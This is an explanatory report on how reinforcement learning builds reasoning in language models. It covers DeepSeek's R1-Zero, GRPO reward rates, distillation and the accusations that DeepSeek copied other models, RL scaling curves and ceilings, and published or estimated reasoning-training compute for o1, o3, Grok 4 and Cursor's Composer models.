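In *RL Grokking Recipe*, Sun, Cao and colleagues (2025) report the clearest case of a model learning to solve problems its base model could not. They adapted Manufactoria, a 2010 browser game about building factories that sort robots by the colored tape they carry, and invented a small programming language for writing solutions. No model could have seen that language in pretraining. On one family of puzzles, a Qwen3 model with 4 billion parameters failed every problem in 128 tries.

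Ordinary GRPO achieved nothing, because no rollout ever earned a reward. Sun and colleagues then rewarded each program for the share of tests it passed. Partial scores improved for about 100 steps and then stalled, with almost no program passing every test. But when they switched back to rewarding only complete solutions, the model could now occasionally find one. Its success rate stayed below 1% for about 450 steps, then rose sharply, and the model eventually solved the whole family of puzzles.

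On a harder family of Manufactoria puzzles, the method raised partial credit a little, but the model still solved none completely. In another experiment, the model learned to write programs that simulate bouncing balls. Training raised its success rate from almost zero to between 60% and 70% on problems that combined features it had practised separately. It still solved almost none of the problems that needed a qualitatively different idea, such as a path that repeats exactly. Sun and colleagues conclude that reinforcement learning can either sharpen old skills or produce new ones, depending on the rewards, the training problems and their difficulty.

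Zhang, Neubig and Yue (2025), in *On the Interplay of Pre-Training, Mid-Training, and RL on Reasoning Language Models*, reproduced both outcomes in a single experiment. They pretrained a 100-million-parameter model on 10 billion tokens of synthetic word problems, each requiring 2 to 10 arithmetic operations. They then applied GRPO with problems from different ranges of difficulty and checked every reasoning step as well as the final answer to rule out lucky guesses.

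On problems like those in pretraining, reinforcement learning raised pass@1 and left pass@128 unchanged, as Yue's group reported. On longer problems, pass@128 rose by up to 42 points. The best training problems had 11 to 14 operations, slightly more than those in pretraining, and the model could sometimes solve them. Zhang and colleagues recommend choosing questions that a model usually gets wrong on one try but gets right at least once in many. *Understanding Reasoning from Pretraining to Post-Training* found a similar split in chess. On easy puzzles, training mostly strengthened moves the model already preferred, while on hard ones it led the model to play moves it had almost never chosen before.

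This suggests that most of R1-Zero's gain on AIME came from drawing out ability that V3-Base already had. V3-Base got 15.6% of its answers right, so it could already solve a good part of the exam some of the time. New combinations of skills probably matter more on the hardest problems, where even a strong base model almost never succeeds.

### How often the base model earns a reward

When Sun's group rewarded only complete solutions from the start, a model that never succeeded learned nothing. A model that rarely succeeds will learn, but slowly, so the compute needed for reinforcement learning depends on the strength of the base model. Apart from what it learns from the small reward for correct formatting, the model learns nothing from a group of 16 wrong answers.

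The chance that a group contains at least one right answer is 1 − (1 − p)¹⁶. With R1-Zero's settings of 16 rollouts for each of 32 questions, two base models of different strength would compare as follows:

| | Right 1% of the time | Right 20% of the time |
|---|---|---|
| Correct rollouts expected in a group of 16 | 0.16 | 3.2 |
| Groups with at least one correct rollout | 15% | 97% |
| Useful questions in a step of 32 | about 5 | about 31 |
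| Rollouts generated for each correct one | 100 | 5 |

The stronger model learns from nearly every question, while the weaker one learns from about one in seven. The difference in learning is wider than the table shows, because the multiplier on GRPO's update averages about 0.38 for the stronger model and 0.04 for the weaker one by Bay and Yearick's formula, roughly a factor of ten.

The compute needed per correct answer differs just as much. At 4,000 tokens per rollout, the weaker model writes 400,000 tokens for each correct answer and the stronger one writes 20,000. The stronger model's lead also grows during training, because each improvement makes the next reward more likely. If every training question had been as hard for V3-Base as the average AIME problem, about 93% of its first groups would have contained a correct answer. Real questions vary in difficulty, so some groups must have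 been all wrong and others all right, but V3-Base's starting success rate was clearly on the favorable side of the table.

DeepSeek learned this by failing with weaker models. According to the supplement to its *Nature* paper, the company began with a 7-billion-parameter dense model and a 16-billion-parameter mixture-of-experts model, and neither improved meaningfully on AIME. As their answers got longer, these models tended to repeat themselves and made poor use of the extra reasoning. Pure reinforcement learning started to work well when DeepSeek moved to models with 32 billion, 230 billion and 671 billion parameters.

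Size can't be the whole explanation, because the Qwen model that Yue's group trained also had 7 billion parameters and nearly tripled its score. The gain from reinforcement learning depends on how often a model succeeds on its training questions, which depends on the questions and the pretraining text as well as the parameter count. *RL Excursions During Pre-Training* (2026) started reinforcement learning from checkpoints saved partway through pretraining. On GSM8K, a set of grade-school word problems, the resulting models did as well as models trained on worked solutions, although they had learned only from their own attempts and a check on the answers.

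In June 2026, Hugh Zhang reported on his blog that a still smaller model, OpenAI's GPT-2 from 2019, reached 24% on GSM8K after further training. That matched a fine-tuned version of GPT-3 that had used more than 100 times as much pretraining compute. However, 24% is a low score, and GSM8K is far easier than AIME. The result is compatible with DeepSeek's failures, because a small model can earn rewards on simple sums but hardly any on olympiad problems.

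Zhang, Neubig and Yue varied how many simple problems of an unfamiliar type a model saw in pretraining, then applied the same reinforcement learning each time. Reinforcement learning carried the model's skills over to that type when these problems made up 1% of the pretraining examples, even on problems with 20 operations, but not when they made up 0.1% or none. V3-Base's pretraining text included mathematics and code, so the model had probably seen some material on nearly every topic that R1-Zero's training questions covered.

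They also tried an intermediate stage, called mid-training, in which the model keeps predicting text, but the text resembles the problems used in reinforcement learning. With the same total compute, mid-training followed by reinforcement learning beat reinforcement learning alone by 10.8% on the hardest problems. Part of an apparent gain from reinforcement learning can therefore depend on the text a developer chose months earlier, which is not reflected in the compute figure for reinforcement learning.

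### Whether DeepSeek borrowed from OpenAI

A base model can also acquire reasoning through distillation, which means training it on another model's output. On 29 January 2025, nine days after R1's release, the *Financial Times* reported that OpenAI had seen some evidence of distillation that it suspected came from DeepSeek. OpenAI's terms forbid customers from using its models' output to develop competing models. OpenAI did not publish the evidence, so outsiders could not judge how much text was involved or which DeepSeek model had trained on it.

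DeepSeek concedes in the *Nature* supplement that some of the web pages in V3-Base's pretraining text contained a significant number of answers written by OpenAI's models, and that V3-Base may have learned from those models indirectly. It says this text came from ordinary web crawling and that it did not deliberately add OpenAI's output in the last phase of pretraining. When *Nature*'s reviewers asked about distillation, DeepSeek's researchers replied that R1 had not learned by copying reasoning examples from OpenAI's models. *Scientific American* quotes one of the reviewers, Lewis Tunstall of the AI company Hugging Face, who could not be certain this was true but thought it likely because other laboratories had obtained strong results with DeepSeek's method.

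The dates make it unlikely that R1-Zero copied o1's reasoning. V3-Base's pretraining text ends in July 2024, two months before OpenAI released o1-preview, and R1-Zero trained without any example answers. OpenAI also hid o1's raw chains of thought, so customers could collect only its final answers and summaries of its reasoning. R1 had more opportunities to copy o1 because it went through two rounds of training on example answers, but DeepSeek says that R1-Zero and a later version of R1 wrote the reasoning for most of those examples.

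Borrowing through the web is harder to rule out. Tunstall's argument from replication doesn't exclude it, because the laboratories that repeated DeepSeek's method also started from base models trained on web text. Worked solutions by GPT-4 in the pretraining text could have raised V3-Base's success rate at the start of reinforcement learning, so that it needed fewer attempts to earn each reward. DeepSeek doesn't estimate how much of the text was of this kind. Any developer that crawled the web in 2024 would have collected some of it, so its presence alone can't explain why DeepSeek did better than others.

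In February 2026 OpenAI told a committee of the US House of Representatives that DeepSeek was still trying to distill American models and was disguising its access to them. Later that month Anthropic accused DeepSeek and two other Chinese companies, Moonshot AI and MiniMax, of using about 24,000 fraudulent accounts to hold more than 16 million exchanges with its model Claude. It attributed about 150,000 of these exchanges to DeepSeek and said some of them used Claude to grade answers, as a reward model would. These accusations concern DeepSeek's later work and are not evidence of how it made R1, but they make its general denials less persuasive.

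### How cheaply reasoning passes from one model to another

DeepSeek's smaller models show how much a developer could gain from distillation. DeepSeek trained six Qwen and Llama models, with 1.5 billion to 70 billion parameters, on R1's fine-tuning examples. The smallest solved 28.9% of AIME 2024 problems, about three times GPT-4o's 9.3%.

DeepSeek also compared distillation with reinforcement learning on Qwen2.5-32B. It trained one copy of the base model with reinforcement learning for more than 10,000 steps and another to imitate R1's examples.

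| Test | Reinforcement learning | Distillation from R1 |
|---|---|---|
| AIME 2024 | 47.0% | 72.6% |
| MATH-500 | 91.6% | 94.3% |
| GPQA Diamond | 55.0% | 62.1% |
| LiveCodeBench | 40.2% | 57.2% |

Distillation scored higher than reinforcement learning on every test and needed much less training. One pass through the 4.3 billion tokens of examples takes about 8 × 10²⁰ FLOP for a 32-billion-parameter model, or 0.03% of the FLOP in V3's pretraining. At 512 rollouts a step, the reinforcement-learning copy had to generate more than 5 million answers, over six times the number of examples that the distilled copy trained on. This comparison leaves out the compute used to train R1, the teacher that Qwen learned from.

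Yue and colleagues found the same advantage in pass@k. A 7-billion-parameter Qwen model distilled from R1 solved more problems than its base model at every number of tries, but a version of the base model trained with reinforcement learning did not. Distillation gave the smaller model ways of solving problems that it would almost never have found by itself, while reinforcement learning could only reward answers the model had already produced.

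This seems to contradict Yuan's finding that imitation fails where reinforcement learning works, but the examples came from different sources. Yuan's model imitated correct answers produced at its own level of ability, while R1's examples came from a much stronger model and included the false starts and corrections in its long chains of thought.

A small amount of data can improve a model enough that the accusations against DeepSeek can't be dismissed on grounds of scale. Training on the few thousand cold-start examples nearly quadrupled V3-Base's AIME score, and 150,000 exchanges with Claude would be almost a fifth as many as the examples DeepSeek used for its smaller models. Still, a developer can't surpass the best model available to it by copying that model, and R1-Zero, which had no comparable teacher, scored higher on AIME than o1 had in September 2024.

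## How results grow with reinforcement-learning compute

The first public hint that reinforcement learning follows a scaling trend was an OpenAI chart of o1's AIME accuracy against reinforcement-learning compute. OpenAI left the numbers off the compute axis, but Ord worked out that it spans a factor of about 100. By Ord's reading, accuracy rose in a nearly straight line from about 33% to about 66%, or roughly 16 points for each tenfold increase in compute.

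Such a line has to flatten somewhere because accuracy can't exceed 100%, but a few data points from one company aren't enough to show where. Other researchers took about a year to publish experiments large enough to look for where it flattens.

### A curve with a ceiling

Khatri, Madaan and colleagues (2025), in *The Art of Scaling Reinforcement Learning Compute for LLMs*, used more than 400,000 GPU-hours on Nvidia's GB200 chips, mostly to train a model with 8 billion parameters on mathematics problems. They held back 1,000 of their roughly 53,000 problems. Every 100 training steps, they sampled 16 answers to each of these and recorded the share that were right. They then fitted this curve to the results:

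R(C) = R₀ + (A − R₀) / (1 + (C_mid / C)ᴮ)

- C is the reinforcement-learning compute so far, which they measured in GPU-hours, and R(C) is the share of right answers at that point.
- R₀ is the share of right answers before reinforcement learning starts.
- A is the ceiling, the share the model would approach with unlimited compute.
- C_mid is the compute at which the model has made half of its total possible gain.
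- B sets how steeply the curve rises around C_mid.

When B is 1, the fraction C_mid / C equals 1 at C_mid, so the model has made 1/2 of its gain. At ten times that compute it has made 1/1.1, or 91%, and at a hundred times, 1/1.01, or 99%. A model that starts at 20% with a ceiling of 60% would score 40% at C_mid, 56% at ten times C_mid, and just under 60% at a hundred times. The first tenfold increase after C_mid adds 16 points, and the second adds about 3.

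In practice, B was usually larger than 1. It ranged from 1.65 to 2.44 in the mathematics runs and was 1.09 for programming problems. With the main recipe's value of 1.92, a model goes from 10% to 90% of its total gain with about ten times the compute, and its gains then level off. If B were 1, going from 10% to 90% would take 81 times the compute.

Pretraining researchers usually fit a power law, as Kaplan and colleagues did for loss. Khatri and colleagues fitted one to their longest run and got a ceiling of 100%, although the model was levelling off near 65%. When they left out more of the early data, the power law's ceiling fell to 74%. The S-shaped curve gave a ceiling of 64.5% both times.

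That run lasted 100,000 GPU-hours. The researchers fitted the curve to the first 50,000 and found that the rest of the run followed it closely. This was an easier test than it sounds, because by the fitted values the model had already made 93% of its gain at the halfway mark and would reach 98% by the end, so the second half could add at most about three percentage points. Three repeated runs of a smaller experiment gave an error margin of two points for the ceiling. The forecast was mainly correct in predicting that the model was about to stop improving, which is still useful to know before paying for another 50,000 hours.

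### What raises the ceiling and what saves time

A ceiling belongs to one model, one set of problems and one way of training. Khatri and colleagues got different ceilings when they changed the scale of the setup:

| Run | Ceiling A | C_mid (GPU-hours) | B |
|---|---|---|---|
| Main recipe: 8 billion parameters, about 14,000 tokens per rollout at most, 768 rollouts per step | 61.0% | 2,542 | 1.92 |
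| Rollouts of up to about 32,000 tokens | 64.5% | 11,272 | 1.89 |
| 2,048 rollouts per step | 64.5% | 10,909 | 1.70 |
| Larger model (Llama 4 Scout) | 71.0% | 4,242 | 1.65 |

Longer rollouts and larger batches each raised the ceiling by 3.5 points, but the model needed more than four times as much compute to get halfway to it. Both changes would have looked worse in a run stopped early. Llama 4 Scout, a Meta mixture-of-experts model that uses 17 billion parameters per token, raised the ceiling by ten points and overtook the smaller model's final performance with a sixth of the reinforcement-learning compute.

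The researchers also tested details of the algorithm, starting from a version of GRPO and changing one thing at a time. Two changes raised the ceiling substantially. The first was to calculate the model's last layer with 32-bit numbers, which reduced rounding errors and raised the ceiling from 52% to 61%. Rounding matters because separate chips generate rollouts and learn from them, and their software assigns slightly different probabilities to the same token, which distorts the probability ratio in GRPO's objective. The second change was to replace GRPO's clipping with a rule called CISPO, which uses the capped ratio only as a weight on each token.

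Other choices, such as how to average the objective over tokens and whether to divide each advantage by the standard deviation of the rewards, mostly affected speed. Running generation and training at the same time on separate chips, and sending new parameters to the generating chips as soon as they were ready, reached nearly the same ceiling with much less compute because chips spent less time waiting. DeepSeek's software alternated between generation and training.

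Whether a training choice affects the ceiling or the speed depends on the rest of the recipe. Khatri and colleagues combined their best choices and then removed them one at a time, in runs of 16,000 GPU-hours, and every version reached a ceiling within two points of the others. The rounding fix made little difference in those runs, although it helped again with Llama 4 Scout. Such a fix seems to matter most in setups that have the problem it corrects.

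An imitation of DeepSeek's recipe became unstable after about 6,000 GPU-hours, as more rollouts reached the length cap. In runs with 768 rollouts per step, training typically became unstable once 10% to 15% of them were cut off, and performance did not recover by itself. This failure doesn't carry over to DeepSeek's own runs, because DeepSeek gave R1-Zero a much higher cap and set the clipping limit to 10 in R1's first round of reinforcement learning, compared with 0.2 in the imitation.

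### How pretraining changes the curve

Khatri's group took the pretrained model as given. *Understanding Reasoning from Pretraining to Post-Training* also varied the pretraining, which would be far too expensive with ordinary language models. Its researchers used chess, where even tiny models learn something. They pretrained models of ten sizes, from 5 million to 1 billion parameters, on up to about 52 billion tokens of human games from the website Lichess. Each move takes four tokens, for the piece, the starting square, the destination and any special event such as a check. The vocabulary has 81 tokens.

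The researchers then fine-tuned the models on chains of thought made of possible continuations, written entirely in chess moves. Finally, they trained the models with GRPO on puzzles with a single correct solution, giving a rollout a reward of 1 only if every move was right. They ran reinforcement learning on models of four sizes (20, 50, 200 and 680 million parameters), starting each from several points in pretraining, for 36 combinations of size and starting point.

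Most of these runs ended long before they reached a ceiling, so the researchers fitted a straight line, which is what the S-shaped curve looks like over a short stretch:

R = f(L) + g(N, T) × (log₁₀ C − 20)

R is the share of puzzles the model solves in one try, and C is the reinforcement-learning compute in FLOP. L is the model's loss at the end of pretraining, N is its number of parameters, and T is the number of tokens it was pretrained on. The first term, f(L), is the value of R after 10²⁰ FLOP of reinforcement learning. The second, g(N, T), is the number of points R rises for each tenfold increase in C.

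Pretraining loss predicted the first term very well. Ranking the 36 models by pretraining loss gave nearly the same order as ranking them by their scores after reinforcement learning. The correlation between the rankings rose from 0.93 to 0.99 as the compute grew from 10¹⁶ to 10²⁰ FLOP. A model's loss at predicting human games was a better predictor of its score after a lot of reinforcement learning than of its score before any.

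The second term grew with the number of pretraining tokens and, more weakly, with model size. A better-pretrained model therefore starts higher and improves faster. The researchers could estimate ceilings only for the 20-million-parameter models, because only those runs were long enough. The ceilings ranged from 12% to 47%, and lower pretraining loss was associated with higher ceilings. All ten models had the same architecture but were pretrained on different amounts of text.

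For the 20-million-parameter model, the best share of a fixed compute budget to use for reinforcement learning instead of pretraining rose from 5% at small budgets to 32% at large ones. At first, the model plays too badly to earn many rewards, so it gains more from further pretraining. Later, pretraining brings smaller improvements, and reinforcement learning becomes the better use of compute. Applied across model sizes, the fitted law puts the best share at about 20% for the 50-million-parameter model and 28% for the 680-million one. These shares are approximate, because scores change little when the split is somewhat off.

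These results also apply only to pass@1. On pass@16, reinforcement learning barely helped the larger models and sometimes hurt them, and further pretraining was often the better use of compute. This may be because, on hard puzzles, training strengthened wrong moves the model already preferred as well as rare right ones. With training, the chains of thought included more and better candidate moves but did not look further ahead. Even after 1,000 steps, few of the 50-million-parameter model's rollouts contained all of the first four correct moves of a long solution.

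To check the results outside chess, the researchers pretrained a language model with about 1 billion parameters on up to 200 billion tokens, mostly mathematical web text. They saved 14 versions along the way, fine-tuned each on worked solutions and trained it with GRPO on about 25,000 mathematics problems. As in chess, versions with lower pretraining loss scored higher after reinforcement learning, and the gain per tenfold increase in compute grew with the number of pretraining tokens. The researchers used a single model size and did not look for the best way to divide a compute budget, so the 5% and 32% figures have been shown only for chess.

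### Dividing a fixed reinforcement-learning budget

The number of rollouts in a run is the number of problems per step, times the rollouts per problem, times the number of steps, so a developer can divide the same compute among these in very different ways. Cheng, Xie and colleagues (2026), in *IsoCompute Playbook*, compared such divisions in experiments that took about 120,000 hours on Nvidia's H200 chips, using three models with 4 to 8 billion parameters. They built one set of easy problems, which the base model solved 30% to 60% of the time, and one of hard problems, which it solved at most once in 16 tries.

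As compute increased, the best number of rollouts per problem rose and then levelled off. Training with small groups of rollouts improved results fastest at first but stopped improving them sooner. On the easy problems, with 32 problems per step, the best group size eventually reached 512, and groups of up to 2,048 did no better. On the hard problems, the best group size levelled off earlier because a large group uses most of its compute on problems the model never solves. Compute was better used there for extra steps on problems the model already solved occasionally.

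On the easy set, large groups made the model more consistent, raising the chance that all four answers were right. On the hard set, they helped the model find rare successes, raising the chance that at least one of four was right. Cheng and colleagues also found that an update that helps with one problem can hurt another. After training, the model almost never solved some easy problems that it had solved at least 30% of the time beforehand. Larger groups spread the improvement more evenly across problems.

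On the easy set, varying the number of problems per step changed the score by 1.9%, compared with 9.2% for group size. On the hard set, the two had similar effects. The number of different problems available also limited the useful group size. With 6,000 problems, groups of 512 gave the best results at large budgets, but with only 500, the model began to overfit and groups of 256 did better.

Khatri's group reported that changing the number of rollouts per problem made almost no difference, but they tried only 8 to 32 and kept the total per step fixed. R1-Zero used 16 rollouts for each of 32 questions, which is few compared with the easy-problem experiments. The best number varied from model to model, so 16 wasn't necessarily a bad choice. With Qwen3-4B and Llama 3.1 8B, for instance, scores on easy problems had levelled off or fallen by the time the number reached 128.

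Wilhelm and Kao (2026), in *Where Should RL Post-Training Compute Go?*, divided post-training FLOP into generating rollouts, updating the model and running any reward model. They trained Qwen2.5 models with 1.5, 3 and 7 billion parameters using LoRA, which trains only a small set of added parameters. When fixed rules supplied the reward, the 3-billion-parameter model scored highest on its own training reward with about 72% of the FLOP going to updates. When a 7-billion-parameter model judged the reasoning instead, the best share for updates fell to about 44%, partly because running the judge took some of the FLOP.

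The best split also depended on the test. The runs with the most updates usually got the most right answers on two mathematics benchmarks, while a middle setting did best when a separate model scored the quality of the reasoning. The differences are small, however. The best runs for the five kinds of reward scored between 69.8% and 71.4% on 500 questions, where chance alone would move a score by about two points. Wilhelm and Kao don't claim to have found a general law. Their stronger point is that the reported total compute can be the same for a run that uses a large reward model and one that doesn't.

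### When the environment changes the curve

All these studies trained models on problems that each had one right answer. In other settings, a model collects many different rewards over time, and learning to get one can interfere with getting another. Zheng, Lyle and colleagues (2026) at Google DeepMind studied this in *An Empirical Study of Reinforcement Learning Scaling Laws*. They trained small game-playing programs, not language models, on two video games, Starpilot and Craftax, using 10¹⁴ to 10¹⁹ FLOP of compute.

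Average game scores were hard to predict, because a game can give large rewards for one discovery and small ones for steady progress. Zheng and colleagues therefore compared each pair of trained programs on the same set of game levels and calculated Elo ratings, as chess federations do. Elo rose steadily with the logarithm of compute. A law fitted to runs of up to 10¹⁷ FLOP predicted the winner's share of games at 10¹⁸ to within about six percentage points. At 10¹⁹, the laws overestimated this share by about eleven points in both games. The predicted best model size for Craftax at 10¹⁸ was off by 3%. The largest run more than doubled the previous best published score.

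They found a reversal of this trend in Craftax, where a larger model beat a smaller one at 10¹⁴ FLOP, lost to it at 3 × 10¹⁴ and beat it again at 10¹⁵. Their explanation is that the models first learn to fight enemies, then forget how to fight as they learn to enter a dungeon, which is worth more. Replacing one skill with another needs no extra capacity, so during the switch the smaller model benefits from seeing more of the game for the same compute. Success rates at the two tasks fit this account.

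From this, Zheng and colleagues argue that no scaling law will hold for arbitrary reinforcement-learning environments. Their results support a weaker conclusion, because both games followed scaling laws over several orders of magnitude and the reversal covered one short stretch. Still, a law fitted only to that stretch would have predicted the wrong trend. Cheng's finding that performance worsens on some problems while improving on others suggests that language models have a milder form of the same difficulty.

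### Ord's case that the returns are poor

In October 2025, Ord compared OpenAI's two charts for o1. Using 100 times as much compute for thinking during the test raised AIME accuracy from about 20% to about 80%. Using 100 times as much compute for reinforcement learning added only about 33 points, about half the slope. At that rate, going from 20% to 80% through reinforcement learning alone would take 10,000 times the compute. A later OpenAI chart for o3, o1's successor, showed a seemingly similar trend, as accuracy rose from about 26% to 88% with a 10,000-fold increase in compute.

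Ord then estimated how much more reinforcement-learning compute it would take to match the step from one GPT generation to the next, such as GPT-3 to GPT-4. Each step had used about 100 times more pretraining compute, which earlier estimates suggested was worth about 1,000 times more compute for answering. If reinforcement learning needs twice as many orders of magnitude as answering does, it would need a factor of 1,000,000. This result is sensitive to the ratio, since a ratio of 1.5 instead of 2 would give a factor of about 30,000.

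Individual runs rose much faster than Ord's line and then flattened, which Ord's line doesn't do. On Khatri's curve, if accuracy could range from 0% to 100%, going from 20% to 80% would take 16^(1/B) times as much compute. Ord's factor of 10,000 corresponds to a B of about 0.3, while Khatri's fitted B values of 1.09 to 2.44 correspond to factors of 13 down to 3.

The two can be reconciled if OpenAI kept raising the ceiling as it added compute, by using more problems, longer answers or better base models. Khatri's results give a rough idea of how much compute that takes. Raising the length cap added 3.5 points to the ceiling and multiplied the compute needed to get near it by about 4.5, or roughly 5 points for each tenfold increase in compute. Ord's line for AIME rises 15 points for the same increase. The tests are too different for a direct comparison, but these results don't suggest that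 Ord was too pessimistic about adding compute to the same model. Ord's numbers are less reliable as a general estimate of the gain from added compute, because a better starting model raised Llama 4 Scout's ceiling by ten points, and in chess the slope grew with pretraining.

Ord at first linked the shallow slope to how little a model learns from a long rollout with a single reward. A reader objected that a constant inefficiency would shift the whole line right without making it less steep. Ord accepted this and turned to R1-Zero, whose rollouts grew longer at a roughly constant rate during training. If rollout length grows in proportion to the number of steps, total compute grows with the square of that number, so a hundred times the compute allows only ten times the steps. That alone would halve the slope on a logarithmic chart. The effect should fade once rollouts stop getting longer, for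 example because of a cap on their length.

Ord agrees that reinforcement learning had so far improved models with little added compute, because it started from such a small base. If it uses 1% as much compute as pretraining, increasing it tenfold raises the total by 9%. Once it uses as much as pretraining, the next tenfold increase multiplies the total by 5.5. Ten times as much reinforcement learning for R1 would have added about 7% to the combined FLOP of V3's pretraining and R1's training, but about 47% to the GPU-hours, because the chips did so little arithmetic per hour during R1's training.

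### A run the size of R1's

R1-Zero's training ran for 10,400 steps and Khatri's longest run for 7,400, each using about 100,000 GPU-hours. These hours are not equivalent, because Khatri's group had newer chips and a model with 8 billion parameters, while V3 uses 37 billion per token. The curve for one run does not show where the midpoint lies for the other.

R1-Zero's AIME score rose 62 points, from 15.6% to 77.9%, and its ceiling can't be higher than 100%. So if the S-shaped curve describes this run, R1-Zero had already made at least 74% of its possible gain. With a B of 1.92, doubling the compute would have added at most about 15 points, or about 5 if the run had already made 90% of its possible gain.

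DeepSeek's observations suggest that the lower figure is closer, as long as the other settings stayed the same. R1-Zero's score jumped when DeepSeek doubled the length cap, which fits Khatri's finding that longer rollouts raise the ceiling. DeepSeek stopped R1's first round of reinforcement learning when results no longer improved.

The chess results suggest the opposite. If the best share for reinforcement learning were 20% of total FLOP, a developer matching V3's pretraining compute would use about 8 × 10²³ FLOP for reinforcement learning, some thirty times the high estimate for all of R1's training. But compute in the chess study was deliberately measured in FLOP, not time. At R1's utilisation, that much reinforcement learning would take more than 4 million GPU-hours, compared with 2.7 million for V3's pretraining. A company that pays by the hour would choose a smaller share, by an amount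 that depends on how busy it keeps its chips.

There are also reasons to doubt that the 20% figure applies to large language models. Judging by the exponents of the two scaling laws, loss falls more than twice as fast with additional pretraining tokens in chess as in ordinary text, so the point at which pretraining stops being worthwhile could be different. The largest chess model in the reinforcement-learning runs had 680 million parameters, about a thousandth of V3's total.

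The researchers tested how well their law extends to new sizes by removing all the runs of one size, fitting the law to the rest and predicting the missing results. The typical error was 1.3 to 1.7 percentage points for the three smaller sizes. It was 4.8 points for the largest, the only one that required extrapolating upwards, even though that size was little more than three times the next largest.

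## Reasoning-training compute in later models

DeepSeek published the GPU-hours used to train R1. Few other developers have done that for a reasoning model, and most that have are small or started from another company's model. For the leading laboratories, the public evidence is a chart with no units, some remarks at product launches and a handful of outside estimates. These sources usually compare a model's compute with its predecessor's without giving the amount for either.

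### The tenfold step from o1 to o3

OpenAI presented o3 with a chart of AIME accuracy against training compute. From the chart, Epoch AI estimated that the final o3 used ten times as much compute as o1, which had come out four months earlier. The presenters did not say what kind of compute the axis showed. The earliest version of o1 on the chart used about a ten-thousandth of o3's compute and still scored around 25%. A model with so little total training compute could hardly have solved an AIME problem, so the axis almost certainly shows only the compute used for reasoning training.

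Nobody outside OpenAI knows how much compute o1's reasoning training used, so we can't calculate o3's total from the tenfold increase. If o1 used as much as R1, Epoch AI's original estimate of 6 × 10²³ FLOP for R1 would put o3 at 6 × 10²⁴, nearly twice V3's pretraining. The settings that DeepSeek disclosed later would put o3 below 3 × 10²³. Epoch AI had doubts about comparing o1 with R1. Because o1 costs much more to run, it is probably a larger model and would need more compute to train on the same number of tokens. OpenAI had reportedly worked on reasoning models since 2023 and may have trained more efficiently, but DeepSeek had fewer chips and more reason to economize.

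Dario Amodei, the chief executive of Anthropic, wrote in a January 2025 essay that all companies were still spending little on the reinforcement-learning stage, that spending $1 million instead of $100,000 was "enough to get huge gains", and that companies were working to raise the sum to hundreds of millions and billions. R1's $294,000 lies between the two smaller figures, but Epoch AI could not tell whether those figures referred to particular models or were only examples.

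### Two models that learned from other models' reasoning

Nvidia reported that the reinforcement learning for Llama-Nemotron Ultra, its 253-billion-parameter reasoning model from early 2025, took 140,000 H100-hours. All of R1's added training took nearly as many GPU-hours, 147,000 on H800 chips. Nvidia started from Meta's Llama 3.1 405B, which took 30.84 million GPU-hours to train, so the reinforcement learning added about 0.5% to that total.

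Epoch AI converted the 140,000 hours to about 10²³ FLOP by assuming that the chips did useful arithmetic 30% of the time, but warned that the rate for reinforcement learning could differ. For R1-Zero, the rate was roughly 2% to 5%. If the rate was the same for Nvidia's run, the run used 1 × 10²² to 2.5 × 10²² FLOP, less than 0.1% of the 4 × 10²⁵ FLOP that Meta used to train the original model.

Microsoft's Phi-4-reasoning is much smaller, with 14 billion parameters. Its reinforcement learning lasted 90 steps, with 64 problems a step and eight rollouts for each problem. Epoch AI took 10,000 tokens as a typical rollout, judging by eye from a graph:

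90 × 64 × 8 × 10,000 ≈ 460 million tokens

460 million × 14 billion × 6 ≈ 4 × 10¹⁹ FLOP

That is less than 0.01% of the model's pretraining compute. R1-Zero generated more than a hundred times as many rollouts. Doubling the factor of 6 to cover generation and the extra passes would still leave the total below 10²⁰.

Both models scored highly on benchmarks, and Llama-Nemotron Ultra was comparable to R1 and o1. These results do not show that o1 or o3 could have been trained with as little compute, because both developers first fine-tuned their models on worked reasoning from stronger ones. Nvidia used text written by R1, and Microsoft used text written by OpenAI's o3-mini. DeepSeek's experiments had shown that such imitation can bring large gains before any reinforcement learning starts. The student model's compute total excludes the compute used to develop the teacher's abilities. A frontier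 laboratory has no stronger model to imitate, so it has to use its own compute to develop those abilities.

In May 2025 Epoch AI argued that the reasoning-training compute of o1 and o3 was probably not many orders of magnitude below that of the largest training runs, which had passed 10²⁶ FLOP. It based this on estimates that R1 and Llama-Nemotron Ultra had each used more than 10²³ FLOP on reasoning. DeepSeek's disclosures show that R1 used less than that, and so did Llama-Nemotron Ultra if Nvidia's chips were as idle as DeepSeek's.

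### Reinforcement learning at the scale of pretraining

In July 2025 xAI released Grok 4 and became the first large developer to say it had run reinforcement learning "at pretraining scale". It said it had used its whole cluster of 200,000 GPUs, and that new infrastructure and algorithms had made the training six times more compute-efficient. A cluster of that size uses as many GPU-hours in about 45 minutes as R1's entire training did.

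xAI's statements about Grok 4 include at least three different factors of ten. Palazzolo, in *Why xAI Spent So Much on Reinforcement Learning*, reported that the company had spent ten times as much compute on reinforcement learning for Grok 4 as for Grok 3. According to R&D World, Musk said that xAI had increased training by an order of magnitude from Grok 2 to Grok 3 and by another from Grok 3 to Grok 4. The same article has an xAI co-founder, Jimmy Ba, claiming ten times more reinforcement-learning compute than any rival model.

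Palazzolo's figure is consistent with the phrase "pretraining scale". If Grok 4 used as much compute for reinforcement learning as for pretraining, then Grok 3 used about a tenth as much for reinforcement learning. But if pretraining compute stayed the same, total compute rose only 1.8-fold, from 1.1 to 2 times the pretraining compute. Musk's second order of magnitude therefore probably also refers to reinforcement learning rather than total training. xAI did not say whether it measured compute in chip-hours or FLOP. Since chips do far less arithmetic per hour in reinforcement learning, a run that matched pretraining in chip-hours could fall well short of it in FLOP.

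Cursor, which makes a programming tool, has gone further with a model it did not pretrain. In early 2026 the agency Digital Applied, relaying Cursor's announcement, wrote that Composer 1.5 had twenty times as much reinforcement learning as Composer 1, on the same pretrained model, and that its post-training used more compute than the base model's pretraining. If nearly all of that post-training was reinforcement learning, Composer 1's reinforcement learning used about 5% as much compute as pretraining.

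About 85% of the total compute for Composer 2.5, released on 18 May 2026, reportedly came after the base model. Creeta's *Composer 2.5 hits near-frontier at 60 lower spend* attributes this widely repeated figure to a graphic in Cursor's launch material, while Digital Applied calls it an estimate by the training company DataCamp. If the figure is right, Cursor used between five and six times as much compute as the Chinese company Moonshot AI had used on the base model, Kimi K2.5. Cursor's share included continued pretraining, mainly to improve the model's knowledge of code, as well as reinforcement learning.

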